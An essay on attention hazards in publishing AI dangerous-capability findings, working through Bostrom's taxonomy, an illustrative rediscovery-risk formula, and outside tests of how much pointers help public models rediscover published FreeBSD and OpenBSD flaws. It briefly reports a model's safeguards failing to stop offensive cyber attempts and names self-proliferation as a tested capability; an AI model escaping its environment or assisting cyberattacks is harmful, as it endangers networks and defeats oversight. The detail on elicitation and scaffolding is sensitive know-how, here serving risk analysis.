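# Attention hazards in publishing AI capability findings that others could rediscover

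## Information hazards and AI capability reports

An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to dangerous ideas or information that are already public or that anyone could find by looking. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2011 as one kind of information hazard, his broader term for the risks of spreading true information. It has since become a practical problem in AI safety, because companies and governments test whether AI models can help with serious harm, such as a biological attack or a break-in to a computer network, and publish much of what they find. Often anyone with an account on the same model could have found it too. A publisher then has to judge whether the report still adds risk, and whether that risk outweighs the benefit to governments, defenders and the public.

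### Tests for dangerous capabilities and the reports on them

Researchers call such a test a dangerous capability evaluation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early programme for testing both a model's capability to cause extreme harm and its propensity to do so. The capabilities it lists include cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running). Attention hazards mostly concern the capability tests in biology, chemistry and cyberattack, where a person with bad intentions could follow a pointer, meaning any detail that narrows the search for a harmful use.

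Testers rely on three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, experts pose as misusers and see how much help they can get from the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that non-experts who used frontier models to write a difficult laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as a group with only internet access.

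Developers use the results to decide what safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits) a model needs to keep it from helping with harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes safety frameworks in which a company specifies in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then checks whether a model has those capabilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models meet this threshold, and treats them as if they do.

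A capability report is any public document that gives the results of such tests. Developers write the longest ones, usually called "system cards" or "model cards". Anthropic's runs past 200 pages and covers biology, chemistry, cyberattack, automated AI research, the model's own behaviour and its general abilities. The model it describes scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Biology experts who red-teamed the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which on Anthropic's rubric means it saves an expert meaningful time. One of the chemists rated its help 0.

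Government institutes publish shorter documents, which differ in how much they disclose. In the trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) pooled results from more than 30 systems, avoided comparing particular models and withheld the details of high-risk tasks. Seven months later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were much more specific in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They named the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave its score of 32% on a public benchmark of exploit development, and reported that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. The developer of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had reported no cyber results, and the figures came from CAISI.

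Independent evaluators make up the rest. For example, the nonprofit METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic cited METR's findings on automated AI research in the system card.

The contents of a good capability report are now fairly well specified. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks publishers to explain which threat the test bears on and to print a sample question with the model's response. Publishers should also describe how the testers built and graded the test, which version of the model they used, which safeguards were active, and how they elicited the model's best performance. Finally, publishers should report scores with margins of error, a human baseline, and a conclusion about risk. However, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation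 Safety Evaluations* (2025), a survey of company reporting, found that developers rarely give results both before and after they add safeguards.

McCaslin and colleagues give good reasons for more disclosure. Thorough documentation helps governments and outside experts avoid both too much caution and too little, and early warning of a capability allows time to build defences. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions data and Merck's concealment of worrying findings about the drug Vioxx as cases where companies controlled the evidence about their own products. But they accept that some details could help malicious users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, raises the broader concern that evaluators may increase the risk they are trying to measure merely by raising awareness of how AI might assist a biological attack.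 Both documents describe these risks in Bostrom's terms.

### Bostrom's definition and his six modes

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition covers both bomb blueprints and plot spoilers. Because it concerns risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, sensibly recommends the phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise the label would apply to all of biology.

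Calling a capability report an information hazard is not by itself an argument against publishing it, because Bostrom sets aside how serious the harms from information hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of information.

Bostrom sorts information hazards by their effects (an "enemy hazard", for instance, strengthens an adversary) and by how the information travels, for which he lists six modes. Debates about AI mostly concern three of these modes.

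A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Someone who receives such data has less to work out themselves.

An idea hazard is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. Shevlane and colleagues apply this concern to AI evaluations, whose results could demonstrate new offensive technologies and so attract investment in them.

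An attention hazard requires no new information. Bostrom argues that drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data raises the risk even when they are already "known", because an adversary faces a vast search among possible ways of doing harm. An idea can sit in the open literature for years without occurring to the person who would misuse it, and each further discussion makes it more noticeable. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it.

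There are three other modes. A template hazard arises when people imitate an example, such as a bad role model. A signalling hazard arises when an act reveals something about the person doing it, as when serious academics avoid a topic that attracts cranks for fear of looking unserious themselves. An evocation hazard arises from how information is presented, since a vivid account can trigger psychological processes that dry prose does not.

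Suppose an evaluator publishes a single finding, that model M gives good troubleshooting advice in field F. Troubleshooting means working out why something failed and what to change, and F can be as harmless as bread-making.

The data here would be M's answers. An evaluator who reprints them gives them to every reader, including those without access to M. The finding alone contains none of these answers, although an evaluator who followed the STREAM checklist exactly would print at least one sample response with it. The idea would be that a person can use a chatbot for troubleshooting at all. That idea applies to any model and any field, and it is new only to readers who have never thought of it.

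The remaining risk is an attention hazard, because readers learn that M is worth trying in F, even though they get none of M's answers and no new concept. A reader who already knew what chatbots do and had an account with M could have asked it the question at any time, but the finding changes what that reader tries first.

Real findings come close to this form. AISI reported that every frontier model it tests now outperforms human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and that the most advanced systems score almost 90% higher than the experts. The institute gave the field and the kind of task but did not name the model, M. That hides rather little, since M could be any frontier model.

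Other material in a capability report fits the same categories, though less neatly. Shevlane and colleagues warn that another actor could train a model on published evaluation datasets, and that a bad actor could reuse elicitation techniques on similar models. Both are closest to data hazards. A published score is an idea hazard when it demonstrates something nobody thought possible, and an attention hazard when it confirms what users could have seen for themselves. Commentators then draw more attention to the findings. Within two days of Anthropic announcing its next pair of models in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a long review of their system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, with headings for biological threats and for cyber.

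All of this assumes that the finding about M is true, because Bostrom deliberately leaves out the harms of false information. If an evaluator, a marketing department or a newspaper exaggerates M's skill in F, and this leads people with bad intentions to try M, the effect may look just like that of an attention hazard, but it is not an information hazard in his sense. It might do less damage, because M will be worse at F than they expected, but it might do more if they keep using M and discover something else it can do.

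When a claim is published, it can be hard to tell whether it is true or inflated. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, compiled the public evidence on an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, to address that doubt. An accurate figure can also mislead. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, from which UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gives it initial access. They also noted that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm. Bostrom's definition covers true information, so it includes the one-in-ten figure but not a headline claiming that the model can break into any company. Reports can also understate a model's capabilities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current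 tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, so a report that finds nothing may be wrong.

### What "rediscoverable" means

A finding is rediscoverable in principle if someone with ordinary access to the model and no inside information could reach it independently. Ordinary access is what the public or a paying customer can get through a chat account, an API or, for an open-weight model, the downloadable weights. Open-weight models are the clearest case because the developer cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards.

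The public could not rediscover many of the results in capability reports. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without harmlessness safeguards that the public cannot use. Access to released models also varies. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but only vetted users get Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept that arrangement for the 5.2 models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A vetted research group might therefore be able to rediscover a finding that a member of the public could not.

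Outsiders' ability to reproduce a result can also change over time. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so outsiders could not simply reproduce those scores. They published the Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the model's parameters by 27 July. After that release, anyone with enough hardware could run the public benchmark on it.

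Others may also be able to rediscover a finding without being able to reproduce the score. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, since the testers may have used private model versions, tests or scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and splits up its tasks). AISI developed its troubleshooting questions privately, so an outsider cannot recompute the 90%. But a laboratory worker can discover that a public model gives good advice by asking it about everyday problems, and a misuser would care far more about the advice than the percentage.

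The claim that anyone could have found a result is easy to confuse with the claim that somebody has already published it. Anthropic has published scores for its helpful-only models that no ordinary user could rediscover. Any user may also be able to find a quirk of a model that nobody has written about.

Another claim is that the finding takes little effort to reach. AISI spent two weeks experimenting intensively with the tools and instructions around one leading model and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. An outsider with the same skill and budget could arguably have done something similar, but few people have either.

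Others won't necessarily find a capability just because finding it takes little effort. Shevlane and colleagues give a harmless example. GPT-3, an early large language model, had existed for many months before researchers demonstrated that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, could significantly improve its performance. Anyone with ordinary access could have tried it. Some users may have noticed sooner and kept quiet, but the wider research community had not.

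The likelihood of rediscovery depends on who is looking and where. The rediscovery rate is the chance, per month or year, that a given kind of person reaches the finding without the report. A professional in F who uses M every day might notice its skill within a week. Someone with a grudge and no background in F might never think to ask, and the risk that a report adds depends on the rediscovery rate among people like that.

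## Why publishing a finding anyone could make can still add risk

Someone who could find a harmful use of a model may never do so, because there are too many other things to try. Bostrom bases his argument about attention hazards on this. In his example, if a country's experts talk mostly about defending against one class of weapon, an enemy may infer that this class deserves more of its effort than the others. The better the experts are at identifying their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to the enemy. Capability reports have the same problem. Evaluators spend their time on the misuse routes they consider most dangerous, so even a report's table of contents gives readers a rough ranking of those routes.

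A report can change what a potential misuser does by narrowing the search, confirming that the effort might be worthwhile, or reaching people who weren't searching.

### Narrowing the search

An example with invented numbers shows how large the search effect could be. Suppose a person has 20 models to choose from and 10 misuse routes in mind, which makes 200 pairs. Only one pair works, meaning that the model gives real help on that route. The person tries pairs at random without repeating any, recognises success, and gives up after five tries. The chance of success is 5 in 200, or 2.5%. If the person then learns from a report that the working pair is one of ten, five tries have a 5 in 10 chance, or 50%. That is 20 times higher, even though the report contains no instructions and the person has the same skill and models.

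This result depends heavily on working pairs being rare. If 20 of the 200 pairs work, five random tries find at least one about 41% of the time, and even a perfect report could only raise that to 100%, about 2.4 times as high. Some fields may already be like this. If every frontier model gives better troubleshooting advice than a human expert, as AISI found, a misuser hardly needs to know which one to pick. Real people also don't search at random, and someone trained in the field would start with the sensible options and might succeed on the second try without any report. A reader who trusts a list that omits the working pair will do worse than one who never saw the list.

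Each attempt on a model that runs on a company's servers also carries some risk of detection. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation into users around the world who asked ChatGPT such questions in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Suppose, again for illustration, that each suspicious attempt has a 2% chance of getting the user banned or reported. Someone who works through 100 pairs, about the average for a random search of 200, has a 13% chance of avoiding both, compared with 90% for someone who needs only five attempts. A pointer can therefore make monitoring less effective as well as save time. If the misuser runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no such monitoring, and the pointer only saves time.

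The security technologist Bruce Schneier disputes that attackers are short of ideas. In April 2006 he asked his blog readers to invent terrorist plots for a group of 20 to 30 unskilled people with about $500,000. Later that month, in a progress report titled *Movie Plot Threat Contest*, he counted 580 comments and concluded that good terrorist ideas are "a dime a dozen" and that the "hard part is execution". Some people had emailed him plots they thought too frightening to post, and others had accused him of helping terrorists.

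I think he is right about plots that anybody can imagine, such as his examples that need only some men with cars and guns.

The objection is weaker for findings about AI, because a finding that a model can competently help with a task is about execution, which Schneier himself considers scarce.

### Confirming that it can work

In the McCarthy-era chapter *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent" of the way to it. He compared research to codebreaking, where the most valuable thing to know is that the message isn't gibberish. He thought the only secret governments might have kept about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and they gave that away. Other countries with able scientists and laboratories would then need only a few years to build one.

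Wiener offered no evidence for the fifty per cent, which is best read as a figure of speech, but the mechanism is plausible. Someone who doesn't know whether anything works has to consider before each try that there may be nothing to find. The searcher in the example above quit after five tries. Knowing that one of the ten pairs works would give them a reason to try all ten, which would raise their chance of success from 50% to 100%.

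Confirmation also helps people who can't recognise success. The example assumed that the searcher could tell a working pair from a useless one, but a novice often can't tell good technical advice from confident nonsense. An expert who publishes a rating has done that checking for them. But confirmation helps little when nobody doubts the capability, and by now few people need a report to persuade them that chatbots can answer technical questions.

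### Reaching people who were not looking

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, described this effect in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), after a research team assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory. He points out that synthetic biologists, who had already assembled far larger genomes, knew this was possible. Most other people would never have made the connection to dangerous viruses, but journalists covering the experiment explained it to them.

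News coverage of AI findings can have the same effect. On 30 September 2026 the hardware news site Tom's Hardware published *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026), about Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The headline mentions hacking and weak safeguards on an open-weight Chinese model, and the article's one-line description names GLM-5.3. People who follow open-weight models closely may have already suspected this, but someone who came to the site to read about processors probably had not. Companies that run GLM-5.3 or have networks to defend could also learn this from the article.

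### A formula for the added risk

An estimate of the risk from a report needs a baseline, as an uplift study does. The risk depends on how much more likely a person is to have the finding than if nobody had published it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would acquire the knowledge even without publication.

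Let r be a person's monthly rediscovery rate and T the number of months that matter, for instance until the developer improves the safeguards. Let q be the chance that the report reaches this person and moves them to try what it describes. Without the report, the person misses the finding in any one month with probability 1 − r, and misses it for T months running with probability (1 − r)^T. The report only changes the outcome for someone who would otherwise have missed it throughout, and it does so with probability q. Publication therefore adds

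q(1 − r)^T

to the person's chance of having the finding. This treats reading the report and rediscovering the finding as independent.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* separates people with minimal expertise, whom a model might help to recreate a known threat, from highly skilled actors. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula over 12 months to two groups roughly like these. The opportunists have little skill and rarely read capability reports. The specialists use the models constantly and read nearly every report.

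| | Opportunists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 5 |
| Monthly rediscovery rate (r) | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance the report reaches and moves them (q) | 1% | 90% |
| Would have the finding anyway after 12 months | about 12 | about 4.9 |
| Extra people with the finding because of the report | about 9.9 | about 0.06 |
| Extra people, weighted by relative chance of success | about 0.10 | about 0.06 |

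The specialists are far more likely to read the report, but almost all of them would have found the same thing within the year. Most of the opportunists ignore it, yet it raises the number of them who have the finding from about 12 to about 22. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument without a formula in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argued that people can share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, but that publicising them is risky if the misusers are many and unsophisticated, because many of them could not have had the insight themselves.

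The last row assumes that opportunists succeed 1% as often as specialists, because someone who has a finding still has much to do before they can cause harm. On that assumption, the two groups add similar amounts of risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a chain that runs from a malicious intention to an idea, and then through several stages of practical work to harm. A pointer supplies part of the idea. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) argues that discussions of biosecurity neglect how hard the practical stages are. These stages depend on materials, expertise and tacit knowledge (skill gained through practice and rarely written down), and even experienced virologists found one well-known experiment slow and difficult to repeat.

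The length of this chain strongly affects which actors pose the most risk. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models attackers of varying power who must get through a series of independent steps. With many steps, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors soon become the more likely perpetrators. Suppose an opportunist is half as likely as a specialist to get through each step. Over seven steps, the opportunist succeeds 1/128 as often, a little under 1%. If a new tool removes three of the steps, the ratio is 1/16, and the opportunists in the table account for about ten times as much added risk as the specialists. A pointer that was nearly harmless to publish could therefore become dangerous when new tools shorten the chain.

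### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts who has the finding at the end of the year and ignores when they got it, so a specialist who reads it in January but would have found it in March counts as no change. If we count months instead, and assume readers act on the report at once, the numbers in the table imply that the report gives the five specialists about 10 extra months with the finding in total and the thousand opportunists about 119. If each opportunist-month is 1% as dangerous as a specialist-month, the specialists account for nearly nine times as much added risk as the opportunists. So a publisher who worries about the first few weeks, as people do with unpatched software flaws, should worry more about the specialists than the table suggests.

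An average rediscovery rate can also mislead. Suppose each specialist is equally likely to be a heavy user of the model, with a 60% chance of rediscovering the finding each month, or someone who never uses it and has no chance. The average is still 30% a month. After a year, the heavy users will almost certainly have the finding and the others won't, so the report adds about 2.25 specialists, instead of the 0.06 it would add if every specialist had a 30% chance. Specialists would therefore have found it anyway only if nearly all of them were looking in the right place.

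Attackers also share findings with each other, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a separate way for them to get the knowledge. If one specialist posts the finding on a forum, the opportunists' rediscovery rate jumps and a later report adds less risk. If nobody has posted it, each reader of a report might pass it on to several others, and the formula understates the effect. The formula also treats all harms as equal, so a stolen password counts the same as a mass-casualty attack.

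The largest omission is the benefit to defenders, who also might not rediscover the finding on their own. Suppose there are 10,000 small organisations with something to protect, and they have the same low r and q as the opportunists. The report then informs about 99 organisations that would otherwise have missed the danger, compared with about 10 extra opportunists. Whether the benefit outweighs the added risk depends on what the organisations can do with the warning. An organisation that learns of a capable hacking model can update its software sooner, but it could do very little against some biological threats.

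### "It is public anyway"

A publisher accused of spreading dangerous information often replies that the information is already public, as happened in 2005 over a paper on the vulnerability of the milk supply. FAS (2005), a newsletter on government secrecy from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the US health department had called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, to withdraw it. The journal delayed publication and then went ahead. In Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, said the paper could be valuable for biodefence and contained nothing important to a terrorist that wasn't already available to anyone on the web. Some scientists who had reviewed the paper opposed suppressing it because they thought its assumptions were alarmist and preferred to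 rebut it.

If Alberts was right about the web, a determined searcher gained little from the paper. But in his reply he didn't address people who would never have searched or wouldn't have known which of the available facts belonged together. In the formula's terms, he showed that r could be high for someone, but publication is harmless only if r is high, or q negligible, for nearly everyone who might do harm.

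Esvelt argues more broadly that each link to a public hazard, though it may seem nearly harmless, adds to a "tragedy of the commons" in which dangerous technical details become easy for everyone to reach. He complains that certain Wikipedia articles conveniently summarise such details and cite the relevant literature, and he deliberately omits the references that would let his readers find them. He does cite the horsepox experiment, presumably because his argument for better screening of DNA orders relies on it and it was already in the news.

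In the same example, one report that reaches and moves 1% of the opportunists creates about 9.9 extra people with the finding. If ten reports each reach a separate random 1%, the total is about 94, even though each publisher has added fewer than ten people. After 200 such reports, the next one adds just over one person, because most of those it reaches already know. The argument that a finding "is public anyway" is therefore weak for a result in three specialist papers, though it is good for subjects that everybody has heard of.

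Esvelt gives no measurements of how much a citation adds. Audiences overlap, so the tenth academic citation probably reaches many of the same people as the ninth. The first article in a popular outlet is likely to matter much more.

### Would attackers get there unaided?

Shevlane and Dafoe examined this question for AI research in general, after a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the trained weights of GPT-2's larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version. They wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile because a malicious actor could easily do the same.

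Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A state running a disinformation campaign may well employ people who can replicate a language model, but many others who would misuse one can't. The students showed that people like them could replicate a model, which is little evidence that the average writer of fake reviews could.

The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone extends upwards to include nearly all experts. If using it takes almost no skill, as with some ready-made software exploits, the zone extends downwards to amateurs. Pointing people to a chatbot also seems to extend the zone downwards, since they can start by typing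 a question. The later steps may still take real skill, in which case many more people could get advice than could do damage with it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how much publication helps defenders, and their answer for AI differs from the one for computer security. Software flaws are relatively easy to find, so attackers may well find them anyway, and a vendor can often write a patch in weeks and send it to every user. Publishing a software flaw therefore tends to help the defence. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. The most likely defenders are also large technology companies, which could often have had the insight themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, leaving aside other benefits such as scientific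 progress and the ability to hold laboratories to account.

Their conclusion probably applies less well to capability reports than to the research papers they had in mind. Evaluators write these reports partly to help developers and governments decide on safeguards, and the developer of a closed model can change its safeguards for every user at once, much as a vendor patches a website. The developer of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can't do this, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

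Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This addresses the same problem as Esvelt's commons, where every contributor can excuse their own contribution by pointing to the others. The drawback is that an evaluator who holds back while a rival publishes gives up the benefits of a warning and prevents very little. But a modest number of organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and they could agree on a common rule more easily than thousands of independent researchers could.

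## How much it helps to be told where to look

In the search example above, a report made success 20 times as likely, but the numbers were invented. Computer security offers some real ones. In April 2026 Anthropic described several software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and over the next few months outsiders tested whether other models could find the same flaws. Some testers gave their models a whole file of code and others a single function with a hint, so their results give a rough measure of how much a pointer helps.

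### What Anthropic disclosed

On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They had found thousands of serious flaws, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential ones, so they described only a few and published sealed commitments to some of the others. Outsiders mostly tested two of the flaws. One, which Carlini and colleagues call relatively straightforward, is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, that can give an attacker complete control of a server. The other, which they call quite subtle, is 27 years old and lets an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

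The researchers had the model rank each project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then started many copies of the model, each on a different file, with a short prompt asking for a vulnerability. On OpenBSD, they made about a thousand runs for under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though they point out that this number only makes sense with hindsight. Someone who knew in advance which run would succeed could have spent about 1/400 as much. This ratio overstates the value of being told which file to search, because the $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, and a second run on the same file might have missed the flaw.

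Outsiders couldn't repeat this work because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. Anthropic's claims about the model were therefore not rediscoverable in the sense used here. But anyone could use a public model to look for the same flaws, and outsiders reproduced some of them.

They also knew where to look. A timeline in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, shows that FreeBSD published its advisory and patch on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic's report. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a patch provides "a roadmap to the bug". According to the timeline, one group of security researchers was already using a Claude model to work on an exploit three days after the advisory. So specialists didn't need Anthropic's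 report to notice the FreeBSD flaw, but the tests below all came after that report.

### One function and a hint

Stanislav Fort ran the best-known test within two days. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, told them it handles data arriving from the network, and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

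The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Fort again gave the models the relevant code and a prompt suggesting which behaviour to consider. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, labelled the OpenBSD code robust.

Fort acknowledges that because the test gave the models the function and a hint, the results are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Fort also argues that any well-built scanning system narrows down the code in the same way before it calls a model. That description is fair, but the system then has to do the searching, and this test didn't measure what that costs.

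A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort responded by running both versions through six models, three times each, and publishing the results. The models flagged the broken function in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A warning was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there as when it wasn't, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have learned very little from most of these models.

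Part of the perfect score therefore came from the prompt, which Fort accepts probably coaxed the models into looking for vulnerabilities. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that the share of flaws caught in C and C++ code differed by about 25 percentage points on average between prompts that stressed the benefit of passing code as safe and prompts that stressed the harm of missing a flaw. Fort's prompt gave the models a location and also implied that something was wrong there, which in Wiener's terms is like knowing that a message isn't gibberish. Someone searching an unfamiliar program has neither the location nor the hint.

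### The whole file or the single function

The most direct comparison is *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software. Semgrep ran each of five models eight times per condition. In one condition, the model got the entire file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, an approach taken from Anthropic's method. In the other, it got only the function that contains the flaw. The table shows how many of the eight runs succeeded. A FreeBSD run succeeded if the model named the right function as its main finding. Semgrep divided the OpenBSD flaw into three parts, and a run succeeded if the model named the right function first and described at least two of the parts.

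| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| All five, of 40 | 2 | 35 | 1 | 29 |

These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ from its own summary totals by a run or two for some models.

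Some of the increase from 2 to 35 successful runs is automatic, because a model that sees only one function will name the right one if it reports anything at all. Gemini named the right function in all eight FreeBSD runs without explaining how the flaw works. If success also requires that explanation, the increase is from 2 to 25 runs out of 40.

The whole-file results also understate how often the models pointed to the right function. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after proposing a different bug. Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function in seven runs as a lesser finding. Checking every finding would have led someone to the right function in 10 of the 40 FreeBSD runs. Being told the function made success on the FreeBSD flaw between 3.5 and 17 times as likely, depending on the scoring.

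Semgrep's headline claim is that none of the five models found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", but its tables show better results. GPT-5.4 named the right FreeBSD function and explained the mechanism in two whole-file runs, with no hint beyond the file. Those runs did not earn Semgrep's top score, which also requires the exact size of the error. But no function-level run on FreeBSD earned it either, and Semgrep still credits three frontier models with identifying the bug in those runs. The text also reports five misses and three empty answers for DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function, while the table shows that DeepSeek named the flaw in several runs.

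The evidence supports the headline better for OpenBSD. No whole-file run described all three parts of the flaw, and only four of the 40 function-level runs did. In one of those four, DeepSeek still concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep didn't test repaired code, so we can't tell how many of its function-level successes the models would have reported there too.

A university test also suggests that knowing the file alone helps little. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with three attempts per flaw. The models found the target flaw in 6 of 54 attempts, including 4 of 9 for the FreeBSD flaw and none of 9 for the OpenBSD flaw. They submitted 53 candidate flaws across the 54 attempts, most of them plausible problems elsewhere in the same file. The score of 1 in 18 for Claude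 Opus 4.7 may be too low, because the model with that label has the identifier of a Claude model from May 2025.

### Letting the model narrow the search

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the security company Vidoc got it to find the same flaw in all three runs, also starting from the file. Vidoc first asked the model to plan how to split the file into chunks, then gave each chunk to a separate copy that could also read the rest of the code. This split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, and that file's flaw was in the 30th.

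Vidoc tried five cases with two public models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither model got more than part of the way on FFmpeg, which processes video, or on wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The Botan prompt gave an extra hint by naming a second file to consult.

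Vidoc's method took 42 separate looks at the file instead of relying on a tip about which function to examine. Scanning a file this way cost under $30, so the tip would have saved less than $30 in computing. It would be worth more if the other 41 looks produced false alarms that somebody had to check, but Vidoc doesn't report a count of false alarms.

Fort's second test, described in *System Over Model*, addressed this problem with a simple scanner that writes a briefing on each file, searches it with prompts tuned to common types of flaw, and reviews its own findings several times. Six models used the scanner on the whole FreeBSD file. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported no flaw in the repaired file in 17 of 18. GPT-5.4 succeeded in three of three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's plain whole-file test. The samples are small, but they suggest that a good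 set-up can provide much of the benefit of a pointer.

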